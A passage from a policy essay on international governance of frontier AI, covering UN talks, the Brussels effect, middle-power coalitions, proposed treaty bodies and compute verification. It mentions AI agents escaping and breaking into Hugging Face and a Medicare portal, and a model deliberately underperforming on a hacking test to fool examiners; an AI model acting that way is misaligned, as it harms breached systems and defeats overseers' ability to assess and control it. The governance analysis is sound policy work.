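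About 125 countries have taken part, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems*. If each had an independent 1% chance of blocking a text, the chance that none would block it would be about 28% (0.99^125). It would be about 75% for 29 countries and 98% for two.

But the number of countries has mattered less than which ones object. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. Leaving out a hundred small states would not have made Russia more willing to accept limits. A speaker at the Internet Governance Forum (2024) argued that including the large military powers in the talks makes agreement harder but would make any rules much more effective. A quick treaty without them would mostly bind countries that weren't building such weapons.

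Consensus can work when powerful countries don't mind giving something up. In 1995, members of the same convention agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before armies had deployed them widely. Autonomous weapons are far more useful to an army, and frontier AI is even more useful.

The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* notes that Guterres had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. In November 2026 governments instead extended the talks to 2028, according to the Berliner Zeitung, citing AP. Even if they agree on a treaty that year, the talks will have taken 14 years, and states will still have to ratify it. Some of the debate has already moved to New York, where consultations in May 2025 were open to countries outside the Geneva group (Acheson 2025, *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS*). The General Assembly can act by majority vote, but that vote cannot bind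 the countries that oppose it.

This record is a poor guide to the prospects of Guterres's framework, which is non-binding and which countries can adopt one at a time without Russia's permission. It is more relevant to any UN attempt to negotiate a treaty opening American and Chinese laboratories to inspectors, because both governments would have to consent and each would worry about giving up an advantage.

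The UN seems best suited to work that needs many countries and little secrecy, such as common tests, shared evidence and help for governments without their own experts. The United States and China can deal with an emergency faster between themselves, but other countries would then depend on them for information. If the next escaped agent turned up on an Australian server, the United States could tell China the same day, and nothing announced so far would require either to tell Australia.

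## Can other countries set rules without the United States and China?

A country without a frontier developer can still decide what companies may sell to its people. The EU used that power to bind American developers through the AI Act. Whether a group of smaller countries could do the same depends on what a developer would give up to keep their customers and what those customers would lose if the developer left.

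### The Brussels effect

The main theory of how this works comes from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. *The Brussels Effect* (2012) describes how European standards spread abroad without treaties or other governments' cooperation. A company that wants European customers follows European rules. If making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making two, the company follows those rules everywhere. Other governments may then copy the rules into their own law.

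Data protection is the best-known case. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a study in which 58% of popular websites gave Americans the right to have their data erased and the right to take it to another service, both of which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) guarantees to Europeans.

Bradford sets out five conditions for the effect in *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021). Frontier AI meets some of them better than others:

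1. The market must be large. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at no less than 15%. That is probably enough to keep a developer interested, though the estimate predates ChatGPT.
2. The regulator must be capable. By May 2026 the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model and still had no access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's institute, which has no statute behind it, had already tested the model. The Commission could not fine a developer for refusing access until August.
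3. Politicians must want strict rules. They did when they passed the AI Act, but CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam?* describes governments in Europe and elsewhere turning from regulation to growth.
4. Whatever the rule covers must be unable to move away. European customers stay where they are, so rules on sales meet this condition. A developer can train a model almost anywhere, so rules on training meet it only if the developer also wants to sell in Europe.
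5. Dividing production between markets must be impossible or unprofitable.

### Can a developer sell Europe a different model?

Whether other countries can set rules without the United States and China depends on what the rules require. If a rule concerns the answers a model gives or who may use it, a developer can comply in Europe alone by adding a filter or an age check for users who connect from there.

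Requirements that affect training are harder to confine to one region. If the EU required developers to leave certain material out of the training data, a European version would need its own training run. Siegmann and Anderljung call such a change "early forking" and expect it to push companies towards a single product. Security against theft is even harder to confine, because a developer usually has one set of weights to protect for all its customers.

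A developer can't sell tested and untested versions of the same model at the same time, but it can sell the model to Americans in March, before the tests, and to Europeans in June, after them. Americans benefit if the developer fixes what the tests reveal, but only after using the untested model for three months.

### When does it pay to comply?

Suppose a developer has revenue of €20 billion a year, €4 billion of it from the EU. Serving its European customers costs €3 billion, so it makes €1 billion there before it pays for compliance. Three other yearly costs matter:

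- compliance (C), such as tests, reports and staff: €100 million
- profit lost elsewhere (L) if it sells the European version worldwide and some customers dislike it: €150 million
- a separate version for Europe (V): €300 million

If the developer offers one version everywhere, it keeps 1,000 − 100 − 150, or €750 million. If it makes a separate version for Europe, it keeps 1,000 − 100 − 300, or €600 million. If it leaves Europe, it gets nothing there. The developer therefore complies everywhere. In general, it prefers one version when L is smaller than V, and it stays in Europe only if its profit there exceeds C plus the smaller of L and V.

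| Change to the example | One version everywhere | Separate European version | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €750 million | €600 million | Complies everywhere |
| L rises to €800 million | €100 million | €600 million | Complies only in Europe |
| L rises to €800 million and V to €2 billion, because Europe's version needs its own training run | €100 million | −€1.1 billion | Complies everywhere |
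| C rises to €950 million | −€100 million | −€250 million | Leaves |

The developer could also stay in the market and ignore the rule. At this turnover the maximum fine under the AI Act is €600 million, while complying everywhere costs €250 million. If a fine were the only penalty, breaking the rule would be cheaper on average unless the chance of the maximum fine were above about 42% (250 ÷ 600). The Commission can also take a model off the market, which makes breaking the rule riskier, but a large market gives a regulator little influence if developers don't expect it to use these powers.

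A small country's market is worth less to the developer. If the developer makes only €40 million a year there, it will leave rather than pay €250 million to comply. Ten such countries with the same rule are together worth €400 million a year, so the developer would have €150 million left after releasing one compliant version everywhere. This works only if the developer pays for compliance once, so the ten countries would have to accept the same tests and reports. Ten similar laws with separate paperwork could drive the developer out again.

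### What developers have withheld from Europe

GovAI examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. Compared with the United States, at least 11% came late to the EU or never came, against 7% in Britain, as Trindade Pereira and Yilmaz report. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, according to tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?*

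Some companies have delayed AI releases in Europe or withheld them. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached European users of its web app 71 days late. Meta delayed or withheld 26% of its releases in the EU. ActuIA reports that Meta suspended the European launch of its multimodal Llama 3 models, which handle images as well as text, rather than deal with the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms.

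Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. The company restored access with an age check for Italians and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. It made these changes only for users in Italy and Europe, not worldwide.

Data protection law caused most of the regulatory delays. Figueiredo (2026) notes that the GovAI researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, though they warned that its enforcement might. Their data ended before the Commission could fine anyone under the Act. They also judged the reasons for delays from public sources, and a company that dislikes a law has an interest in blaming it.

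Britain kept a data protection law much like the EU's but has had fewer delays. The researchers attribute the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and its slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. A coalition could avoid the delays caused by slow guidance if it published its guidance before its rules took effect.

Some evidence suggests that the AI Act influences companies outside the EU. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies, in which nearly half of those that mention the Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU. But a company may mention the Act because it sells in Europe, without changing what it sells at home.

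### Chip machines, data centres and public money

These countries control more than access to their markets. The Netherlands has 18 million people and no frontier developer, but the Dutch company ASML is practically the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Open Canada's *Canada Can Become Critical to the World* presents ASML as the kind of asset that makes a smaller country hard to coerce.

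The Dutch government licenses exports of ASML's machines, but US export law also applies to them because they contain American parts. At American urging, the Dutch government has used its licences to keep the most advanced machines out of China.

Using them against American developers would be much harder. ASML sells to chipmakers such as TSMC in Taiwan, not to OpenAI. If ASML stopped deliveries, chips already in American data centres would keep running, but new chips would become scarce everywhere, including in Europe. ASML would also lose sales, and the United States could withhold parts in return, so a government is unlikely to take this step just to make developers report incidents.

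Data centres give more modest leverage to countries with land and clean power, such as Canada. National and local authorities grant the permits and grid connections. A country that hosts a training run has authority over the site and could make inspection a condition of the permit. But the developer might then build elsewhere, and most of the world's AI computing power is already in the United States. Canada has asked for much less in its agreement with AI companies on new data centres, which is voluntary and mainly concerns noise, pollution, and water and electricity use, according to Global News.

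Every government also controls what it buys. *AI Diplomacy for a Multipolar World* (Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes, 2026) describes an American executive order meant to keep federal agencies from using AI that the administration considers "woke". A European ministry could similarly refuse to buy models from developers that have not had an independent audit. It would then have to use a worse or more expensive product, and one ministry is too small a customer to change a developer's policy.

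Joint purchasing would help with that. If 20 governments each spend €50 million a year on AI, a joint contract is worth €1 billion a year. EU countries have done this before, when they bought Covid vaccines together. The drawback is that each government gives up some choice of supplier. The European Commission has a motive to try it. King & Spalding's *Reading Between the Lines* quotes a Commission report that treats public bodies' reliance on AI from outside the EU as a threat to democratic governance.

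### Proposals for a bloc

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney warned that middle powers would "be on the menu" unless they acted together against coercion by the strongest states. A month later in New Delhi, Dutch prime minister Dick Schoof, who was about to leave office, called for a bloc to develop norms for responsible AI. He also wanted its members to "create our own AI", according to Hindustan Times' *Netherlands PM Schoof urges global bloc for responsible AI, cites India partnership*.

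Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr have since proposed a plan similar to the ten-country example. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the EU's members would open their combined markets only to developers that accept independent audits and testing before deployment. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises the plan, which also includes shared testing facilities and a common system for reporting incidents.

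ECFR's *Capability club* proposes starting with technology instead. The EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea would pool research, give each other access to computing centres and offer the results to poorer countries. Joint rules might follow. ECFR chose this order because most of these governments care more about innovation than regulation. Japan's AI law, for example, concentrates on innovation, and India regulates AI lightly.

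Shared models would also make shared rules easier to enforce. Suppose the developer in the example saves European businesses €10 billion a year. If they have no substitute, its departure costs them the full €10 billion, ten times the profit the developer gives up by leaving. If a jointly built model could provide 80% of the benefit, the departure would cost them only €2 billion, and the developer would have more reason to take a threatened ban seriously. Such a model would also have reduced the harm from losing Fable in June.

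Heijmans and colleagues, at the Dutch institute Clingendael, add a political reason. They argue that American and Chinese models reflect their makers' priorities, so countries that can choose and adapt open models have more say over the AI they use.

Building a competitive model would be difficult, but the club may be able to get enough computing power. ECFR counts on a €20 billion EU programme for facilities that would house up to 100,000 advanced chips. At the speed assumed in the first section, that many chips would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. But the best models improve every few months, so the club would have to keep paying for new ones. So far, members have mostly supported domestic work. Canada announced $1.6 billion for its developer Cohere, though it has also joined Germany in giving $300 million to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's project to build safer AI.

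### Why a bloc might not hold

American companies would design most of the chips in those facilities, and Washington can restrict their export. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) concludes that the EU depends far more on American digital services than the United States does on European ones. This dependence helps to explain why countries outside the two AI powers tend to favour non-binding rules, as the Brussels think tank CERRE observes in *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026).

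The United States can also use trade to punish other governments for their rules. After the Commission fined Google in July 2026, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, according to *ЕС получил право проверять модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google* (2026). The EU sells the United States roughly €500 billion of goods a year. An extra tariff of five percentage points on all of them would raise €25 billion a year if trade did not shrink, about forty times the fine in the example. American buyers would pay part of that, but European exporters would still have good reason to lobby against the next fine.

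US pressure may already have affected the EU's rules. World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked tariff relief to changes in Europe's digital rules, and suggests that unfinished standards were not the only reason the EU postponed part of the AI Act. Bradford (2025) argues that Europe should treat America's retreat from AI governance as a chance to lead, and should not give way "out of appeasement or misplaced fear". In early 2026, Trump did drop his demand to own Greenland after financial markets fell and European governments prepared trade measures of their own. But those governments were defending an ally's territory, and they might not be as united over an AI testing rule.

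Several of the countries in ECFR's proposed club have also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things that AI needs. Japan, South Korea and Britain were early members. The Netherlands signed in Washington in the summer of 2026, and the Government of the Netherlands (2026) said the European Commission and other EU members intended to follow. Members can still regulate AI, but a government that has promised to help keep the chip supply secure can hardly threaten to interrupt it. ASML is therefore even less useful now as leverage against the United States.

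The members' interests also differ. Nine months after Davos, the response to Carney looked "distinctly patchy", according to Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order*. Brazil, India and South Africa questioned Canada's mandate to lead them, and Schoof himself thought India too big to count as a middle power. Mok (2025) points out in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that many countries now want national models and national AI companies. This makes them willing to join a bloc but reluctant to pay for a model built elsewhere.

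### What a coalition could enforce

Members could set conditions for selling in their countries, including conditions on how a developer tests models that it never sells there. They could, for example, require every developer that sells to their citizens to report escaped agents to a joint office, which would warn all members. A developer that hid an incident would risk fines in each country and the loss of its customers there. Britain is already considering whether to make reports of serious AI incidents compulsory, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026)

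Members also have full authority over laboratories on their own soil, including Mistral in Paris, Cohere in Toronto and much of Google DeepMind, which is based in London. If Britain used that authority too harshly, Google could move DeepMind's work to California.

The coalition could only ask for access to a laboratory in San Francisco. It could shut a developer out of its markets for refusing, but it could not stop a training run in Texas or obtain a model that the US government won't release. It would also have little influence over a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models for free, because that developer has few sales to lose.

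## Which new international institutions are proposed, and would they work?

Foreign inspectors can enter a laboratory in San Francisco only with American consent, and governments normally grant that kind of access by treaty. The leaders who issued the September call wanted an international institution that could enable verification, but they left its design open. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new bodies. Such proposals are usually modelled on the UN's climate panel, its civil aviation organisation, the nuclear inspection agency or the physics laboratory CERN. An AI body based on one of these is likely to work only if the conditions that helped the original also hold for AI.

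### The climate panel's head start

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports what is known from published studies and does no research of its own. Governments nominate the scientists who review the studies. For one recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023).

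Scientists had carried out international climate assessments for almost two decades before governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, and they could study the climate without a company's permission. Research on the risks of advanced AI is younger, and companies hold much of the data. The UN's new Scientific Panel has already run into this problem. Ho and colleagues, who proposed a similar commission, doubted that a body with broad political representation could build a consensus fast enough to keep up with AI, and thought less formal panels might do better.

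The Global AI Observatory, one of the proposals that Maas and Villalobos review, would be a more useful addition. It would keep a standard database of incidents and a register of the most important AI systems. If developers reported every escaped agent in the same format, scientists could calculate the number of escapes per thousand tests. At present, the best public figure for OpenAI is a contested count in a lawsuit.

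### Certify the country, not the company

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes safety standards and audits how well each country's regulator applies them. It can't ground an aircraft, so other countries enforce the standards. In 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided that Mexico's regulator no longer met ICAO standards, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in 2023. This works because airlines need to land abroad and a border authority can easily spot an aircraft.

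Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would do the same for AI through an International AI Organization:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards and write them into national law.
2. The organisation certifies countries whose regulators enforce those standards.
3. Members refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries chips.
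4. A country can be required to apply these trade bans to keep its own certificate.

The last rule is clever because governments often hope that others will bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker. Under this rule, a government that ignored a violation would put its own exports at risk.

The standards sketched in the proposal would require developers to get a licence for models above 10^24 FLOP and to inform their national regulator before building one. That would bring internal models under supervision. Because the regulator would be domestic, a company would not have to show its secrets to foreign officials.

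The United States, however, has no frontier statute and no regulator for frontier models, so it could not get a certificate. Members would then have to ban products containing American AI, including much of the software their own businesses use. They would probably make an exception or lower the standards until the United States passed. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests starting with a few major players. That could work if the United States were one of them. Mexico, for example, accepted the FAA's verdict because it needed the American market more than the Americans needed Mexican airlines.

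Customs officers would also struggle to enforce an import ban on software. For example, a payroll program from Dublin may send queries to a model in an uncertified country, and officers could not tell this from the program itself.

Even willing countries would have to agree on which models to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 jurisdictions define the models they cover, and that 15 of those use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Two governments with different compute thresholds can agree on a number, but it is harder to establish whether a law on models that generate content covers the same models as a law on models with many uses. Almost all 20 jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms, which would give negotiators a starting point.

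### Why CERN is hard to copy

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results. Governments could agree to these terms because discovering new particles was not going to be profitable.

Frontier AI is almost the reverse, since companies can pay for the machines and sell what they produce. Ho and colleagues therefore limit their "AI Safety Project" to research on making models safe. It would have its own computing power and engineers, and would study companies' models by agreement. Companies might refuse for fear that a visiting researcher would copy a model. Ho and colleagues point out that researchers who study a model's internal workings may not need the newest one, and that those who test its behaviour can often do so without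 seeing its weights. The project could also draw safety researchers away from the laboratories that need them, so the paper suggests joint appointments.

Under Andrea Miotti's far more ambitious proposal, which Maas and Villalobos also describe, a single international facility would develop the most advanced AI, and everyone else would have to stay below a compute limit. The United States proposed something comparable for nuclear energy in 1946, when it alone had the bomb. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the Americans would have kept their weapons until the controls were in place. Today's leading companies and governments would be hard to persuade, because they would have to give up their lead in return for a share in a laboratory run by others.

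### Is AI enough like uranium?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the most popular model for a new AI institution. Axel Voss cited it in the European Parliament, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarises Robinson's (2025) plan to have an international AI agency operating by 2028.

Under IAEA safeguards, a country declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors compare the country's records with their own measurements, and use seals, cameras and samples to detect missing material. If the records and measurements don't match and the country can't explain why, the agency's board can refer it to the UN Security Council. The comparison with AI depends on four premises.

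A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce because they are difficult to make and detectable because they give off radiation. The IAEA assumes that a country with eight kilograms of plutonium could build a bomb. Advanced AI chips are also scarce, since few companies can make them, and large clusters of them use a lot of electricity, which makes them easier to detect. But the chips have many legitimate uses, and a chip looks the same whether it is training a dangerous model or recommending films.

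Inspectors also can't measure a model's danger as they can measure radiation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No instrument can make this kind of distinction between neural networks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that an inspector can weigh uranium without being able to build a bomb, but needs ability comparable to a model's to judge what it can do. For example, a model that deliberately did badly on a hacking test might fool an examiner who didn't know how to hack.

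The Non-Proliferation Treaty rewards countries that forgo nuclear weapons with access to civilian nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate on disarmament, and they accept inspections of their own facilities only voluntarily. Trager and colleagues note that these powers also share an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else.

An AI agency could offer a similar deal to countries without frontier developers, giving them access to models in return for following the rules. But its most important inspections would be in the United States and China, and the nuclear system largely leaves the equivalent countries alone. A deal on sharing technology works best when those behind have no hope of catching up, which may be true of the Netherlands but not of China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature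 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

**Inspectors with access.** The IAEA can request a special inspection when its information is insufficient, but it can't force entry. North Korea refused such a request in 1993 and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme came to light in 1991, and governments responded by agreeing on wider inspection rights in 1997. The IAEA's discoveries in Iraq and Iran depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, according to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026).

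*The Open-Weight Paradox* lists what might trigger extra scrutiny of a data centre, such as a missed report or a pattern of computing that doesn't match the declared work. For example, if a company says its data centre answers customers' questions, the centre should be busier by day than at night. If it runs at full power around the clock for four months, an inspector would have good reason to visit, but the company could reasonably object that a visitor who can examine a training run may learn how to copy it.

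**Referral to the Security Council** has sometimes worked. The IAEA's board referred Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December with American and Chinese support. But both countries have a veto, and neither would vote to punish itself. Referral could therefore deter a rogue AI project in a third country, but not one in the United States or China.

AI thus partly fits the first premise, and fits the other three only for countries that don't lead in AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a study in which Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that none was a perfect fit.

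### A better precedent from Chernobyl

The nuclear system's rules on reporting accidents suit the incidents of 2026 better than its inspections do. On 28 April 1986, fallout from Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine set off radiation alarms at a power plant in Sweden. A reactor had exploded at Chernobyl two days earlier, and the Soviet government had not warned anyone abroad. By September governments had negotiated a Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect in October. It requires a member country to warn others without delay if an accident on its territory could send dangerous radiation across their borders. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined.

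Maas and Villalobos list this convention among the promising examples that AI proposals have not yet explored. An AI equivalent would require a government to warn another country as soon as it learned that an agent from its territory had broken into a system there. It would not need inspectors, a limit on training or a vote in the Security Council.

A government can only warn others about an incident it knows of, so members would also need national reporting laws. If the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline had been in force when OpenAI's security team logged the Medicare breach on 12 August, the US government would have known by 15 August. It could have told the Australian government the same day, more than three weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia.

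### Can inspectors see a training run?

Inspection by compute relies on large training runs needing many chips for a long time. Suppose a treaty requires permission for any run above 10^26 FLOP. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run at that threshold takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, which is 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, on 25,000 chips. With servers and cooling, those chips would draw roughly 35 megawatts, nearly as much as 30,000 American homes.

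Inspectors wouldn't have to find every chip in the world. A developer that managed to hide 2,500 of them would need more than three years for the same run. But the inspectors do have to know what the chips they have found are doing. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested a method in 2023:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights during training, in a form the owner can't secretly change.
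2. The developer later gives the inspectors a record of the run, including the data and the code.
3. The inspectors repeat a few short stretches of the training and check that the results match the snapshots.

Repeating 1% of the run on the same 25,000 chips would take a little over a day. A developer that had secretly trained something else would have to produce a false record that matched the snapshots.

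Better algorithms undermine any fixed threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would become much easier to hide:

| Years from now | Computation needed | Time on 25,000 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 116 days | 7.9 years |
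| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 39 days | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 13 days | 322 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4 days | 107 days |

Faster chips would shorten these times further. The agency could lower the threshold every year, but it would then have to inspect more and more ordinary businesses.

Developers could also avoid licensing by splitting a training run across smaller data centres. The sketch by Trager and colleagues would license data centres with more than 1,000 chips, so a developer could put 1,000 chips in each of 25 buildings without needing a licence. Even if slow connections between the buildings wasted half the chips' time, the run would take 232 days instead of 116. To prevent this, the proposal would require data centres to report customers who train frontier models. That would expose a customer who rents from several companies, but not a developer that owns all 25 buildings and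 doesn't report itself.

Training after the main run causes a different problem. Developers now improve a finished model by having it attempt many tasks and rewarding the successful attempts. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, so it looks to an outside observer like ordinary use. The work is also easier to split between sites. A treaty could count all the computation that has gone into a model, including any earlier model it started from, but inspectors would then need records from every company that had worked on it. Dozens of companies may have worked on a model that anyone can download.

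The methods that seem usable today are the simplest: counting new chips as they leave the few factories that make them, and putting inspectors inside data centres. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuous physical access. They think remote checks by the chips themselves are at an early stage, and easy to evade if nobody knows where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that several imperfect methods could add up to an effective system, but warns that better algorithms or distributed training could make verification much harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the technical options for tracking chips and enforcing limits. It does not cover consumer graphics cards, nor does it cover legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which may well decide whether inspectors are let in.

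### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The strictest detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers believe that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards such AI, possibly for decades.

Their draft would ban all training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Both limits are far below the thresholds in existing laws; the EU's is ten times the proposed ban's limit. The 400-billion-parameter model described earlier would exceed that limit 36-fold. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take 18 days to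 reach 10^22 FLOP and almost five years to reach 10^24. But after three years of threefold annual improvements, they could match today's 10^24 model in 67 days.

That is why the draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limits on chips alone would eventually force governments to monitor home computers. The ban would affect perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of specialists, and governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. A follow-up, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), considers whether the ban should extend to decentralised training methods, because they would make the treaty harder to verify.

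The case for the treaty depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. The draft treats a 10% chance of extinction as more than enough to justify it. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming that AI outperforms people at every task. A government that accepted that figure would find it hard to call the treaty excessive, but one that put the chance a thousand times lower would expect to lose decades of medical and scientific progress for little gain.

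The draft also came too late for part of its plan to work. It would preserve access to existing AI, assuming the world could stop before anyone trained a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues concede that once such a model exists, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive measures. By the summer of 2026, agents running on finished models had broken into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and a freeze on new training would have left those models in place.

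### Who would run it, and for whom?

The MIRI draft would put an Executive Council of the United States and China in charge, though other powerful states could join later. Two governments can amend a treaty quickly, but almost everyone else would live under rules they had no part in making. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, as few as one to ten people might control superintelligence. That is a serious answer to anyone who worries about the power of chief executives, but it doesn't explain why the council should have only two members at first. Trager and colleagues would give seats on their board to frontier states, other states and independent experts.

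Renata Dwan told Goldberg that poorer countries suspect safety rules would keep AI from them. Ho and colleagues suggest a partnership like Gavi, which finances vaccines for low-income countries, to buy or develop AI for countries the market neglects, but they doubt that access would be enough without schools, power and local businesses to make use of it. Sharing powerful models also gives more people the means to misuse them. A more limited scheme could follow the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which stores uranium that a member can buy if its normal supply fails for political reasons. An AI equivalent could keep a capable model running for hospitals and ministries whose supplier had cut them off, as Anthropic had to do in June. But uranium keeps for decades, while an AI bank would have to replace its model every year or so, and would need permission from developers' home governments to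 have one.

The objection about sovereignty applies most strongly to inspections, but countries have sometimes accepted them. Under the 1987 missile treaty, the United States let Soviet inspectors live near a missile plant in Utah and watch its gates for 13 years, because American inspectors got the same rights at a Soviet plant. In 2001, however, the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention after years of negotiation, saying that it would put trade secrets at risk without catching cheats. AI resembles biology in that private companies do most of the work and the same equipment serves good and bad purposes.

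Negotiations can also take too long. The IAEA opened in 1957 and got its wider inspection rights 40 years later. Trager and colleagues hoped that a summit could start a process to settle the structure of their proposed organisation within six months. The Bletchley summit took place soon afterwards, but three years later no such organisation exists. The Chernobyl convention took five months because the accident had just frightened governments and the commitments were modest.

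### How the designs divide the work

| Design | Setting rules | Checking compliance | Enforcing | Answering to the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment (IPCC) | None | Only what others disclose | None | Public reports |
| Certification (ICAO) | Minimum standards for national laws | Audits of national regulators | Trade bans by member states | Through national parliaments and courts |
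| Inspection (IAEA) | Limits in a treaty | Inspectors on site, with consent | Referral to the Security Council | Reports to governments, partly confidential |
| Joint research (CERN) | None | Could develop better tests | None | Published results |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Strict limits on training and research | Chip tracking, inspectors and intelligence | Sanctions, then stronger measures | Through a council of two governments at first |
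| Early warning (Chernobyl convention) | A duty to notify | Depends on national reporting laws | Little beyond loss of trust | A prompt warning to the affected government |

Certification covers the most tasks, because each country's law supplies the penalties and its courts can review them. But it requires the kind of statute that the US Congress has not managed to pass. An early-warning treaty would do much less, but governments could have one soon. An inspection agency makes sense only once the United States and China each fear the other's models more than they fear inspectors in their own laboratories.

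### What parliaments could do

A treaty binds states, so a national law would have to require companies to admit inspectors. Legislators would therefore usually vote twice, first on the treaty and then on the law that carries it out.

Legislatures can get more from their first vote on a treaty if they get involved during the negotiations. In 1985 the US Senate set up a group of members to observe arms talks with the Soviet Union. When the missile treaty reached the Senate in 1988, its leaders postponed the debate until the two governments had settled disputes about what inspectors could examine. The Senate then approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. The European Parliament can also refuse an agreement, as it did in 2012 when it rejected an anti-counterfeiting agreement that the EU and most of its members had already signed.

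After a legislature ratifies a treaty, the law it passes to implement the treaty can undo what it agreed to. The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and a year later Congress passed an implementing law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. A similar clause in an AI law would let a government keep inspectors out of any laboratory it chose.

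Governments can also set up an organisation without a treaty, as Trager and colleagues point out they did with the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which monitors elections. This saves time but denies parliaments a vote on ratification. Under the certification scheme, parliaments would still have to pass the licensing rules and often the trade bans, so they could set conditions, such as yearly reports from their country's representative on the board.

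Once the body was running, a committee in each parliament could question that representative and decide whether to renew its country's contribution. Some members would need clearance to read confidential inspection reports. Parliaments could also control withdrawal, as Congress did in 2023 when it barred the president from leaving NATO without congressional approval. President Trump had withdrawn from the 1987 missile treaty in 2019 without asking Congress.

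Of the plans that Maas and Villalobos describe, only Whitfield's gives legislators their own body, a parliamentary assembly attached to an AI treaty to monitor how it works. The Council of Europe has had an assembly of national parliamentarians since 1949. It can't pass laws, but it elects the judges of the European Court of Human Rights. An AI assembly that could elect the inspection agency's director, and summon the director after an incident, would give legislators from countries without a frontier developer a say over the people who inspect such developers.
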